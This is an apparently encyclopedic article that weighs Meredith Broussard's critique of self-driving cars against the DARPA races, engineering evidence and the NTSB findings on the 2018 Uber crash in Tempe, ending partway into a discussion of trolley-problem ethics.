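# Meredith Broussard's critique of self-driving cars

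## Broussard, the DARPA robot-car races and her ride in 2007

Meredith Broussard is an American data journalist who writes code to find stories in data, and a professor at New York University. Her book *Artificial Unintelligence: How Computers Misunderstand the World* (MIT Press, 2018) has a chapter on self-driving cars. She argues that the cars work only in easy conditions, that nobody has settled whom they should protect in a crash, and that helping drivers better matters more than replacing them. Altschuler (2018), in a mixed review titled *Meredith Broussard’s ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, read her as insisting that the cars will never be safe.

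Broussard started as a software developer at AT&T Bell Labs and the MIT Media Lab, and later wrote features for The Philadelphia Inquirer. She told the podcast host Van Ness (2022), in *Getting Curious with Jonathan Van Ness & Meredith Broussard*, that she left computer science because of sexism.

The book criticises what Broussard calls technochauvinism, the assumption that the technological solution is always the best one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talking with Meredith Broussard about ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, she gives the example of a board book. A small child can't yet use a mouse, but a board book never runs out of power and survives being drooled on. Another example came from her own reporting. She had planned to build software to help children in Philadelphia's public schools pass the state's standardised tests, but discovered that the people who write the tests also write the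 textbooks, so a child mostly needed the book. The schools didn't have enough books, or the money to buy them, while people were spending heavily on classroom technology and doing it badly, she told Van Ness. Broussard used a computer for that investigation and doesn't oppose computers in general, but she wants people to ask whether a computer is the right tool before using it. In the book, she asks that question about self-driving cars.

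### How a car drives itself

A self-driving car is one whose computer does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions, with no human watching the road. Designs differ, but most run through the same steps many times a second:

1. Sensors take measurements. Cameras record images, radar picks up large objects at long range, and lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.
2. The software works out where the car is. It combines satellite positioning (GPS) with motion sensors and the turning of the wheels, and often compares the surroundings with a stored map.
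3. It recognises objects: a kerb, a parked van, a cyclist. Broussard explained image recognition to Van Ness as a comparison of grids. The computer turns a picture into a grid of pixels and checks whether a shape in it matches, more or less, a shape already in memory.
4. It predicts where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds.
5. It plans a path and a speed that keep clear of them.
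6. Motors turn the steering wheel and work the throttle and brakes.

An error at one step affects the steps after it. If the software misses a pole at the third step, the planner can work perfectly and still steer the car into the pole.

Engineers grade automation from 0 to 5, by how much of the work the software does and what remains for the human.

| Level | The software | The human |
|---|---|---|
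| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and stays responsible |
| 3 | Drives in some conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives within set limits, such as one city | Has nothing to do inside those limits |
| 5 | Drives anywhere | Has nothing to do |

Level 2 is driver assistance. The best-known example is Tesla's Autopilot, whose name misleads people. In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a road barrier, killing the driver, whose hands had been off the wheel for six seconds. Hackaday, a site for hardware hobbyists, objected to calling such a car self-driving, since the person behind the wheel was ultimately responsible for driving it. Today's robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, are level 4, and no car has reached level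 5.

### From seven miles to a city course

The self-driving cars of 2018 developed largely from three races that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held between 2004 and 2007. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA offered prize money to anyone who could speed up their development.

In DARPA's first Grand Challenge, on March 13, 2004, fifteen robots set out on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert for a prize of $1 million. The best covered 7.3 miles, according to Sebastian Thrun in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*. Nineteen months later DARPA held a second race, over 132 miles, and doubled the prize. Five of the 23 vehicles that started finished the course. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg converted by Thrun's team at Stanford, won in just under seven hours.

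Better vehicles explain little of that jump. Before both races, DARPA told competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could manage the whole course. The Stanford team decided to treat navigation as a software problem, and *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes one difficulty that illustrates what this involved.

Stanley had five lidars on its roof, tilted down at the road ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a threshold, 15 centimetres in the team's test. But a car on a rough track pitches and rolls, and the software's estimate of the car's tilt is never exact. At 30 metres, an error of half a degree shifts a point's apparent height by about 26 centimetres, enough to make flat road register as an obstacle. On the team's test data, this rule marked 12.6%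 of drivable ground as obstacle, and some of these false obstacles were large enough to force the car off the road.

Thrun and colleagues noticed that the false heights grew with the time between two laser scans, because the error in the tilt estimate drifts. So they had the software calculate the probability that a height difference was real, given the time elapsed, and mark an obstacle only when that probability was high enough. They set the thresholds by machine learning, using data from a person driving the car over clear ground. The software labelled the ground the car had crossed as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacle, then adjusted its settings to fit those labels. The share of good road that it mistook for obstacle fell to 0.002%.

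Speed raised a second problem. The lidars could map obstacles out to about 22 metres, which was enough for 25 miles an hour, but the team thought the car would need to reach 35. A camera has a longer range, but the look of a desert road changes with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens. As the car drove, Stanley's software therefore kept learning the colours of the ground that the lidar had just found to be drivable, and searched for the same colours up to 70 metres ahead. If it found no clear corridor within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour.

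The figures for false obstacles compare two versions of Stanley's own software, so they don't measure its improvement over the robots of 2004. Four other vehicles finished in 2005 without Stanley's code, so some of the improvement since 2004 must have had other causes. More development time was probably one of them. Mary Ellen Randall, whose North Carolina team did not enter the 2004 race, told Wax (2008), in *Autonomous Vehicle Development*, that money was short and that one year had seemed too little development time for anyone to win.

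The desert race also left out much of what makes driving hard. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team the route as a list of 2,935 waypoints with speed limits. When a fast robot caught up with a slow one, officials paused the slow one so that the other could pass it like a parked car. The robots hardly needed the fourth step in the chain, predicting what others will do.

It entered the Urban Challenge, which DARPA held on November 3, 2007, at a former air force base in Victorville, California. The robots had to cover 60 miles in under six hours while obeying California traffic laws. Eighty-nine teams applied, and DARPA invited 35 to an eight-day qualifying event, where the robots merged into two-way traffic, parked between other cars and took their turn at four-way stops. Eleven reached the final, where they shared the streets with one another and with thirty professional drivers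 in Ford Tauruses fitted with safety cages. Each team received its list of checkpoints only five minutes before its launch.

Almost half the field was out of the race by mid-morning. Officials stopped one robot, TerraMax, moments before it drove into a building, and the Cornell and MIT cars bumped sides at low speed as they tried to share a lane. Six vehicles finished. Stanford's car crossed the line first, but Carnegie Mellon's finished a minute later with a better time and won the $2 million prize.

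### Little Ben

One of the six was Little Ben, a Toyota Prius from the University of Pennsylvania and its partners, Lehigh University and Lockheed Martin. Broussard had written about the car for the July/August 2007 issue of The Pennsylvania Gazette, the university's alumni magazine, while the team was still getting it to work.

Her article describes the engineers in the empty parking lot of a Boeing plant near the Philadelphia airport on a Sunday afternoon. Little Ben carried laser sensors on a roof rack and a GPS receiver, and a rack of Apple's small Mac Mini desktops did the computing. An electric motor worked the steering, gas and brakes. When the autopilot was on, a safety driver (someone who takes over when the software fails) rode in the passenger seat with one hand on an emergency stop button. The team had spent about $100,000 by then.

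On the first run that afternoon, the car moved forward a few feet, lurched left and right, and veered off its path. A light pole stood directly ahead, and one of the students, Alex Kushleyev, hit the override and the brakes. The lasers were scanning the area, but the software had not registered the pole as an obstacle, which is a failure at the third step. The students rewrote some code and tried again, but the engine made a grating noise and the car headed for a parked snowplow. After more rewriting, Little Ben drove laps of an oval course so evenly that its tyres almost exactly followed the tracks of its first lap. Tully Foote, a student who had already worked on a desert-race robot at Caltech, said debugging was nine-tenths of the work on a project like this.

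The work produced results within months. In demonstrations in July and October, the car handled a four-way intersection, avoided obstacles and passed other vehicles at suitable moments, according to Penn Today's *Penn's Autonomous Car "Little Ben" Advances to the Finals* (2007). In the final, it was the fourth car to cross the finish line. It probably exceeded the six-hour limit, since Wax credits only MIT's car, among the three finishers that won no prize, with beating that time. Still, DARPA had given eleven other teams up to $1 million each for development and Little Ben's team nothing, and Lockheed Martin's *Philadelphia-Based Autonomous Car Finishes DARPA'S International Urban Challenge Competition* counts it as the only finisher from the unfunded group.

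### The ride

Broussard first rode in a self-driving car in 2007, and she recounts the ride in her book. She told New Humanist in 2018 that she had expected to "vomit, or die, or both". According to MacSurfer's *Artificial Unintelligence, book review*, the car nearly drove into a cement wall, and one of the engineers in charge shrugged and said "It happens". The book summary on Broussard's website calls the ride alarming and says she concluded from it that "the cyborg future is not coming any time soon".

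Broussard very likely rode in Little Ben at the Boeing lot, an inference based on the year and her access to the team. Her magazine article doesn't explicitly say that she rode in the car, but she writes that at low speed it feels like a carnival ride, which suggests she did. The near-misses don't match, however, because the article mentions a light pole and a snowplow but no wall. She may have ridden on another day, or left the wall out of a short piece for an alumni magazine. The mood also differs. In 2007 she found it "unsettling, but thrilling" to watch the steering wheel turn in front of an empty seat, and she could almost picture 89 robot cars moving quietly down a street together, but in the interview eleven years later she expressed only fright.

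There is no reason to doubt that a robot car frightened Broussard in 2007, since such cars frightened even their makers. The magazine feature *Say Hello to Stanley* opens with Thrun clinging to an armrest in the Mojave while his Touareg bucks and swerves at 35 miles an hour. That car went on to win the 2005 race. Near-crashes were common in testing and were a poor guide to how the same car would perform a few months later.

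A ride like this does show one way a self-driving car can fail. If the car was Little Ben, its lasers could sweep across a solid object and its software could still leave the object off the map. A human driver who was awake and looking would not miss a light pole in an empty lot. But one passenger on one afternoon cannot find out whether engineers can make such failures rare enough. The race couldn't settle that either, because the six finishers drove only about 360 miles in total, on a closed course, at a time when Americans were driving more than 70 million miles for every road death.

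One ride also can't show how quickly the technology was improving. Cars in the DARPA races covered 7.3 miles of desert in 2004, 132 in 2005, and 60 miles in traffic in 2007. Broussard told New Humanist that the technology had improved since her ride, "but not enough for everyday use". Her ride in a 2007 prototype is no evidence for that last part, which is about the cars of 2018. In 2017 she looked for a company in Pittsburgh that would sell her a ride, found none, and test-drove a Tesla instead, with Autopilot off because the salesman said that regulations barred him from turning it on. Her experience of a car steering itself thus seems to have been about a decade old when the book came out, so her claim that the cars weren't ready for everyday use has to rest on her engineering arguments.

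## Her technical case in the 2018 book

By the autumn of 2016, some Uber customers in Pittsburgh were riding in cars that steered themselves. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that in October of that year Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, described a new version of the Model S as having "full self-driving hardware". Broussard had feared for her life in a robot car in 2007, so the obvious question for her was what had changed since.

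Reporters who rode in Uber's self-driving cars found people still doing part of the work. Fortune (2016) described a Reuters ride in which the Uber driver took control for pedestrians, as company rules required. MIT Technology Review's *What to Know Before You Get In a Self-driving Car* (2016) described a ride with one employee behind the wheel and another monitoring a computer, and judged that autonomous vehicles were nowhere near ready for the roads.

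After her failed search in Pittsburgh in 2017, Broussard posed as a customer and test-drove a Tesla Model X in New York, with her husband and son in the back. *The trolley problem*, an excerpt from the chapter, describes the drive (Broussard, 2019). The car began braking as soon as she lifted her foot from the accelerator, which disoriented her, and another driver honked. The cobbles of Clarkson Street felt less bumpy than usual. On an empty block behind a shipping facility, the salesman urged her to "open it up", and the acceleration threw everyone back in their seats. She liked it so much that she did it again on the highway. Her own car seemed to shake on the way home.

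After the drive, she called the Tesla "amazing" as a car but said she was "skeptical" of it as an autonomous vehicle. The drive can't have taught her much about its autonomy, since Autopilot was off. According to MacSurfer, she said that cars had improved since 2007 but still carried the same fundamental risks. She based this answer on an argument about what computers can do and a few claims about particular parts of the car.

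### The edge-case argument

Broussard starts with machine learning, in which a program adjusts its own settings to fit examples. Thrun's team had used it to set a few thresholds in Stanley. By 2016 engineers were using huge quantities of labelled data to train deep neural networks, layered programs that can learn to tell, say, a cat from a dog without being given rules. In a passage quoted in TLF Research's *Book Review* (2020), Broussard accepts that this is "great for routine tasks inside a formal universe of symbols". That describes the board game Go, which has fixed rules, but not a street full of "gloriously unpredictable" people, where the program controls what she calls a "two-ton killing machine".

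Streets produce edge cases, rare situations that the software's designers or training data did not cover. Issues in Science and Technology lists a landslide, a street entertainer, an attempted carjacking and a confused driver going the wrong way on a freeway. The roboticist Rodney Brooks found examples near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Parked cars line both sides of the one-way streets there, so one stopped truck blocks the road. One two-way street has room for only one lane, so when two cars meet, one must find a way to pull over.

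People can usually work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, but Broussard thinks computers can't because they "aren't capable of using common sense", as she told New Humanist. In *BOOK REVIEW*, Tolepbergen says the core problem in her account is that computers lack sentience, by which he means the capacity to reason about the future. Broussard concludes that designers must plan for people to handle the edge cases by hand, because otherwise nobody will. She calls this "hand curation", a phrase TLF Research also quotes, but the phrase doesn't specify who does it or when.

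Safety engineers largely share her premise. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains it in statistical terms. A program trained on driving data from sunny days learns the patterns in that data, and the patterns are different in rain. The same article calls edge cases a problem that is never going away. They also matter more as the standard rises. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew (2026) that executives would not worry if the bar were 99.9%, but that carmakers had learned it was closer to 99.997%. The higher standard allows three failures in 100,000 instead of 100.

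Broussard's argument is weak where it moves from common sense to driving. A car needs some forecast of where other road users will go, but software can calculate one without being sentient. A car also doesn't need to understand every strange situation. It can stop for a street entertainer without knowing what one is. But on one of Brooks's streets, a car that stops because it is confused blocks everyone behind it.

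How much common sense a car needs also depends on where it drives. The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* gives the example of shuttles on corporate campuses. They follow a single road between two points, where little unexpected can happen, and they move slowly enough that an unexpected event does little harm. Taxis limited to certain city streets meet more edge cases, and a level 5 car, which has no limits on where it can drive, meets the most. Broussard's argument is therefore strong against level 5. For level 4, it shows that the work will take a long time and that some failures will remain, but not that the cars can't work.

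People at companies like iMerit also meet her demand for human effort in a way she doesn't seem to have had in mind, by curating edge cases by hand in an office before the ride. The carmaker Rivian has its customers' cars, if the owners agree, record unusual scenes for use in training, according to InsideEVs' *Autonomous Driving Tech Is Power-Hungry. Can Modern EVs Really Handle It?* None of this gives the car common sense. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of machine learning, complained in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that safety in a driverless car still depended "too much on the vagaries of data, and not enough on reasoning". He and Broussard agree about the method's weakness, but judging whether it makes the cars too dangerous to use also requires knowing how often they crash.

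### Lane lines, snow and stop signs

Broussard made most of her specific claims in an essay for The Atlantic in March 2018, days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Nextgov also published it as *Self-Driving Cars Still Don't Know How to See*. She describes a car that moves through a three-dimensional grid by GPS, keeps its lane by photographing the painted lines, and finds obstacles with lidar. She then explains how each part can fail.

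Broussard's first objection is that the cars "can't operate on streets where the line markings are worn away", and many streets in New York are like that. Some cars of the period did have this trouble. In 2015 Lex Kerssemakers, a Volvo executive, took the mayor of Los Angeles for a drive in a prototype that lost its way. "You need to paint the bloody roads here!" he said, according to Issues in Science and Technology. But cars can also steer without painted lines. Stanley had won its race on desert tracks that had none, and a car with a detailed stored map can locate itself by kerbs and buildings. Her claim fits a car that follows painted lines with a camera, but she applied it to all self-driving cars.

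Her argument about the weather was stronger. She wrote that lidar works badly in rain, snow or dust because the laser beams bounce off the particles in the air instead of the cyclist behind them. She was right about the mechanism, and it was a serious limit in 2018. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had sent minivans to Lake Tahoe during record snowfall in early 2017, but Waymo's *Beating the Heat* (2017) mentions the trip only in passing and gives no results. The trip suggests that Waymo was working on driving in snow, but doesn't prove that its cars could do it. Even Marcus, another critic, wrote in 2023 that snow and rain weren't "quite as much" of a problem as they had been.

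Broussard's argument about image recognition relies on laboratory tests in which small changes to a picture caused a neural network to misidentify it. She writes that if someone puts a sparkly unicorn sticker on a stop sign, the software may no longer recognise the sign, so the car drives through. But a few sentences earlier she mentions that engineers can mark a stop sign on the car's internal map, so that the car stops there even if the camera doesn't recognise the sign. A sticker would then cause trouble only at a sign missing from the map, or in a car without such a map. She doesn't discuss how often a sticker would prevent a moving car from recognising a sign that its camera records from many distances and angles.

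### The comparison with mislabelled photographs

Broussard adds that these networks are the same type of algorithm that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Google's engineers could not find the source of the error, and one of them told a man whose picture the software had mislabelled that "machine learning is hard".

If the comparison carried over to driving, cars would be more likely to miss dark-skinned pedestrians. The Argument's 2026 article *No, Waymos aren't racist* traces the studies that have looked for this gap. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* found one in early vision software in 2019. In 2023 researchers circulated a draft paper in which the detection systems they tested missed about 39% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31% of light-skinned ones. In the published version, the systems missed 29.7% of dark-skinned and 30.2% of light-skinned pedestrians, a difference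 that chance could explain. The Argument's writer thinks the results changed because of a better image set-up. Both the published paper and another study found that the software had more trouble detecting children than adults.

Broussard's worry was reasonable in 2018, and the first study to test it partly supported it, but the later figures don't. None of these figures measures the failure rate of a robotaxi, because the researchers tested image software that was not Waymo's. Waymo's cars also use lidar and radar, which measure a person's position and shape regardless of skin colour. A child is still a smaller target for cameras, lidar and radar, and is also harder for human drivers to see.

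### The jammer and the fire truck

GPS jammers are illegal but easy to buy online for about $50. Broussard cites a report by the journalist Kashmir Hill that truckers use them to get through toll booths without paying. She asked New Humanist's readers to imagine sending a child to football practice in a driverless taxi. In her scenario, a truck with a jammer pulls up alongside at high speed, and "the driverless car is going to crash, with your kid inside".

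The jamming is plausible, but Broussard is too certain that it would cause a crash, because GPS is only one of the car's methods of finding its position. The others let it keep estimating where it is for a while after losing the signal, and a car that matches its lidar readings to a stored map can correct that estimate as it drives. In the same chapter, Broussard quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as saying of such maps that "the streets are digitized in great detail". Lidar also measures the distance to the next vehicle directly, without GPS. A jammed car might lose track of its lane if its other methods were poor, and what happened next would depend on how its designers had prepared for that.

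In Broussard's example, a fire truck idles at the side of the road. To save processing power, she writes, a self-driving car predicts future positions only for objects that seem to be moving, such as pedestrians and cyclists. It makes no prediction for the parked truck, so it can't react in time when the truck pulls out. A human driver knows that a fire truck might move and is ready for it.

She says that the car "can't see" the truck, but the mechanism she describes is a failure to predict. A parked truck is still an obstacle on the car's map, and the sensors measure it many times a second. Once it starts to roll, software of the kind she describes would begin to forecast its path. The software would lose the time between the truck's first movement and the first forecast, plus the head start that a human driver gets from expecting trouble. Whether this delay would cause a crash depends on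 speeds, distances and how quickly the human would have braked, and she gives no figures for these.

The 2016 Florida crash, in which a Tesla failed to detect a truck, does not clearly support her case. The truck was crossing the road, so a rule that ignores stationary objects would not explain the crash, and the car was running driver assistance rather than a self-driving system.

### Five thousand watts

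Broussard's claim about electricity is the easiest of her technical claims to check. She writes in the chapter that continuous autonomous driving needs two onboard servers, one to operate the car and one as a backup. She says that together they generate about 5,000 watts, enough to heat a 400-square-foot room, and that "no one has yet figured out" how to fit in the cooling.

She was right about the backup. Lucid, which is building cars for Uber's robotaxi service, still describes installing two high-performance computers in case the primary one fails. Her wattage figure was high, though not absurd. Slashdot's *Driverless Cars Are Giving Engineers a Fuel Economy Headache* cites an October 2017 Bloomberg report that put prototypes at two to four kilowatts.

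Engineers had already dealt with the cooling before the book came out. In July 2017, Waymo described almost a year of heat tests on its Chrysler minivans. The engineers began in a wind tunnel that can reproduce the highest temperatures ever recorded in the United States, then drove the cars up desert grades, along the Las Vegas Strip and through Death Valley, taking more than 200 measurements a second. They reported that the car could cool itself with the engine at full power and the self-driving system at full capacity. Waymo was describing its own product, but an outside report also suggests that the heat could be managed. Planetizen's *Self-Driving Cars Hog Power* (2018) quotes a Wired article saying that some prototypes needed water cooling, with hoses and radiators that took up space. This was inconvenient, but it worked. An ordinary petrol engine gets rid of more than five kilowatts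 of heat through its radiator.

The electricity mattered more for range. The early robotaxis of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used 1.5 to 3 kilowatts for autonomy. At two kilowatts, the autonomy system would use 40 kilowatt-hours over a 20-hour shift, or two-thirds of the car's original battery, in addition to the energy needed to move the car. Hyundai's robotaxi version of the Ioniq 5 had an official range of 168 miles, compared with 303 for the consumer version. Consumption has since fallen. InsideEVs puts Waymo's Jaguars at about one kilowatt and reports an industry target of 500 watts, a tenth of Broussard's figure.

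### A passenger alone in Austin

Broussard writes in both the chapter and the Atlantic essay that all self-driving car "experiments" to date have required a driver and an engineer on board at all times. In the chapter, she adds that only a technochauvinist would call this success.

The description fits the cars that Uber was running in Pittsburgh, but not a ride that Google's project arranged in Austin, Texas, in 2015. According to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one*, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone down an ordinary street in everyday traffic, with no test driver or police escort. The car dealt with four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian pushing a stroller, and it made left turns across oncoming traffic. Mahan had ridden in the project's cars twice before, in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort, and in 2014 in a closed parking lot. The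 test driver from 2012 wrote the account and watched the solo ride from the pavement.

Waymo published this account as the Google project was taking its new name, well before Broussard's book appeared, so "all" and "at all times" were wrong when she wrote them. The ride also fits poorly with her statement that the cars work well enough in "easy driving situations". Her example is a clear day and an empty highway with fresh lines, and the Austin ride had the clear day but not the empty highway. Still, it was one passenger in one city, on a route the company chose, and the account comes from the company. In the months afterwards, the fleet covered another million miles with test drivers aboard. Broussard's point would have held if she had written that the companies almost always kept staff in the car, and had asked why they needed to.

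### Tesla as evidence about self-driving

Broussard's Atlantic essay calls the Uber death of March 2018 the second that a self-driving car had caused in the United States. She doesn't name the first, but she almost certainly means the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a truck in Florida in May 2016 while Autopilot was steering.

The truck was crossing the highway on a clear, dry afternoon. The Tesla failed to brake and hit it at 74 miles an hour, and the lower half of the car passed underneath. Autopilot had been on for 37 and a half minutes of the 40-minute journey, and Brown's hands had been off the wheel for 37 of those minutes. He touched the wheel eight times in response to warnings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that he would have seen the truck if he had been looking. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, established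 that the car had not detected the truck but could not determine why from the data.

Brown's death shows that Tesla's driver assistance could miss a truck, but not how often a car with lidar and a stored map would, because the two systems are different. Hackaday made the same objection after the two crashes of March 2018, saying that the Tesla and Uber systems "aren't even comparable". Hackaday's *Fatalities vs False Positives* (2018) describes how Tesla's software misidentified a lane split and accelerated the car into the barrier.

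Issues in Science and Technology disagrees. It argues that it would be convenient for some people, but a mistake, to treat Brown's case as irrelevant to fully self-driving cars because his car was not one. Brown was one of many drivers whom the technology had lured into behaving as if their cars drove themselves. That is a fair reason to discuss Autopilot in a chapter about hype, but it doesn't support a claim about how well self-driving cars drive.

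Brown's death also complicates Broussard's own remedy. She wants engineers to build "human-assistance systems" instead of systems that replace people, but Autopilot is a human-assistance system. Brown died after he was tempted to leave more of the driving to Autopilot than it could handle, a risk that would disappear in a car that really needed no driver. Her examples of good assistance are parking cameras and an alarm that sounds when the car drifts out of its lane, both of which leave the driving to the person. Her case would have been stronger if she had distinguished these from Autopilot.

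### Reviews of the chapter

Most reviewers found Broussard persuasive. Aggarwal (2019), in *Book Review*, called the assessment of self-driving cars "especially sobering" and agreed that mathematics can park a car but doesn't scale to the many tasks of driving one. Aggarwal also warned that scientifically minded readers might find the technical explanations too simple, and Broussard's claims about GPS and lane lines support this criticism. Gilbey (2018), who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, thought in *Artificial Unintelligence* that Broussard's experience as a coder gave the book a depth of understanding missing from some other books.

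Altschuler dissented, writing that Broussard's hostility to automation and artificial intelligence often takes her "over the top" and that she would have been more convincing had she looked at some of the benefits of digital technology. He was criticizing the whole book, but the criticism fits the car chapter well enough. The chapter includes limits that were real in 2018, such as snow, alongside a cooling problem that engineers had already solved.

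Wilson (2018), in *Artificial unintelligence*, called Broussard's book the best he had read about computers and thought that the deaths of a Tesla driver and a pedestrian that spring reinforced the chapter on self-driving cars. He also suspected that Google's self-driving car would "go the way of Google Glass", the computerised spectacles that flopped, a stronger conclusion than Broussard's arguments could support. By the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars had driven at least 240 million miles, according to an estimate by The Argument.

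## The Uber death of 2018 and her ethical and social objections

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system was approaching at about 45 miles an hour, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

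Broussard's Atlantic essay came out within days of the crash. "The inevitable happened," she wrote, before discussing the sensor problems that she also describes in her book. In the text that Nextgov republished, she says it was too soon to tell whether the car had been "programmed to save the occupants and kill the bystander", whether the software had malfunctioned, or whether something totally unexpected had happened. She thought the industry faced a moral reckoning if the car had been programmed that way.

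### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board took 20 months to answer her question. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software then repeatedly changed how it classified her.

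| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or none |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
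| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time it relabelled an object, it discarded that object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, most of them stationary. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber's engineers had not programmed it to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

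The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. When it ended, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether.

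Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking it allowed. The chance to save Herzberg came in the four seconds before the emergency, while the software was relabelling her.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy,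 and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at walking pace could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down before hitting her.

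The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and traced several contributing causes to Uber's "inadequate safety culture." Uber's self-driving division had over a thousand employees but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It had cameras pointed at its safety drivers but seldom checked the recordings. The NTSB also faulted Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

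### How Broussard's reading compares

The sensors did detect Herzberg, despite the headline of Broussard's essay, "Self-Driving Cars Still Don't Know How to See". The failures were in recognition and prediction, the third and fourth steps in the chain. Broussard's fire truck example is the closest to this case, since it also involves software that predicts an object will stay in place and is late to correct that prediction.

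Her broader argument about edge cases fits the crash less well, because jaywalking is common. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely saw it, Uber trained them for it, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The engineers had not accounted for ordinary behavior that their own colleagues knew about, which is in some ways a worse failing than the one Broussard describes.

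Nothing in the car's data suggests that the software weighed the life of Vasquez, who was in the car, against Herzberg's. There was no need to, because hard braking would have put Vasquez at little risk.

Broussard ends the essay by claiming that every test car carries a driver and an engineer, and adds that "even with that safety measure, a pedestrian has died". But the Tempe car carried only Vasquez. Uber had dropped the second employee in the autumn of 2017, which let it put more test cars on the road. Broussard could have made a stronger point if she had known this, because Uber had abandoned the safety measure she thought had failed.

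### The trolley problem and the Mercedes remark

The suggestion about favouring occupants came from a longer ethical argument in her book. She starts with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is heading for a crowd and you can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the excerpt from the chapter, Broussard says Google and Uber hired philosophers to work out such choices for their software and that "it hasn't worked well".

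Broussard's main example is a remark by Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes safety manager, at the 2016 Paris motor show. He said that a car that can be sure of saving only one person should "save the one in the car". Broussard imagines a Mercedes skidding towards children at a school bus stop beside a tree. She writes that the software will hit the children, whereas a person would probably steer into the tree "because young lives are precious". She then asks whether readers would get into a car with their child if it were set to sacrifice its occupants instead. In both cases, programmers the passengers have never met have made the decision. She therefore argues that "death is a feature, not a bug", meaning that it results from a deliberate choice and not a programming mistake.

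Von Hugo's reasoning was less callous than the quotation sounds. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, explains that von Hugo thought a car should protect the people it has most control over, because what happens next to anyone it swerves to spare is uncertain. He was also describing future cars, while Broussard writes as if Mercedes had already programmed its cars this way.

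Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, disowned the remark within days. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints the statement, in which Daimler said that von Hugo had been misquoted, that neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh human lives, and that German law forbids choosing one person over another. Daimler had an obvious motive to deny the remark, but the denial was public more than a year before the book came out, and Broussard leaves it out of her account.

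German guidelines have since made Broussard's own answer to the bus stop scenario problematic as well. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued the 20 guidelines in 2017, and according to Foley & Lardner's *German Regulators Craft Guidelines Addressing the Ethical Issues Raised by Driverless Cars*, they prohibit any distinction between people based on age. Software that spared the children because they were young would break that rule. The commission's view of programmers, however, was close to Broussard's. TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

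### Braking and the distribution of risk

Many people who study the ethics of self-driving cars think the trolley problem is the wrong place to start. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from the physics of tyres that braking in a straight line is always the least risky option. A tyre has limited grip, and any grip used for turning is unavailable for braking. The car also lacks enough information about what it would hit if it swerved. In Broussard's example, the car is already skidding, so it has lost much of the grip it would need to steer into the tree.

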